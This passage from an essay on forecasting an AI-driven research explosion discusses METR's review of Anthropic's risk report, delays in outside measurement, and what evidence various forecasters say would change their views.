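Companies hold most of the data these tests need. METR had the right to say when Anthropic had removed something and whether a finding depended on it, so readers can at least tell when evidence is missing. CSET found that recent transparency rules in California and the European Union reveal little about automated research. It suggests that companies give governments detailed figures privately and give the public a more general account. Some participants with government experience valued the information companies already shared informally, and CSET warned that strict legal duties could make companies more guarded.

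Disclosure doesn't guarantee agreement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, credits Anthropic with voluntarily revealing a lot of new information, some of it alarming. But METR, which saw non-public material, found in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk of catastrophe was very low.

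Measurements also arrive late. METR published its review of Anthropic's models as of 15 July on 5 November, almost four months later. At the pace Kinniment and colleagues measured, the time horizon doubles in less time than that. Some delay is unavoidable because training and testing take time. If AI suddenly made research three times as fast, outsiders might not find out until months later.

### Statements made in advance

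People find it harder to explain away a result if they said beforehand that it would change their mind. In his conversation with Cotra, Narayanan was clearer than most about what would change his. One sign he accepted was AI rapidly taking over broad decisions inside AI companies. Anthropic estimated that Claude led about a quarter of the company's research and development in August, but that doesn't meet Narayanan's condition because people still supervised the work and set its direction.

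Naam admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI, and he asks for better data. A reliable measurement showing that the loop is already close to sustaining itself would refute his estimate of the loop's strength.

Proponents have more often committed themselves to dates. The *AI 2027* forecasters have moved their dates both earlier and later, so evidence can change their timelines. It is less clear what would persuade them that an explosion won't follow once AI has automated AI research, because they can always replace a missed date with a later one. Yudkowsky did say that smooth progress to average human ability, before AI could improve itself, would count somewhat against his view, and AI's progress has since been fairly smooth.

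The coming year will also test Cotra's extrapolation to superintelligence. If nobody deliberately slows down and Anthropic is still improving its models at only about twice the old rate in late 2027, the acceleration will not have compounded as the extrapolation assumes.
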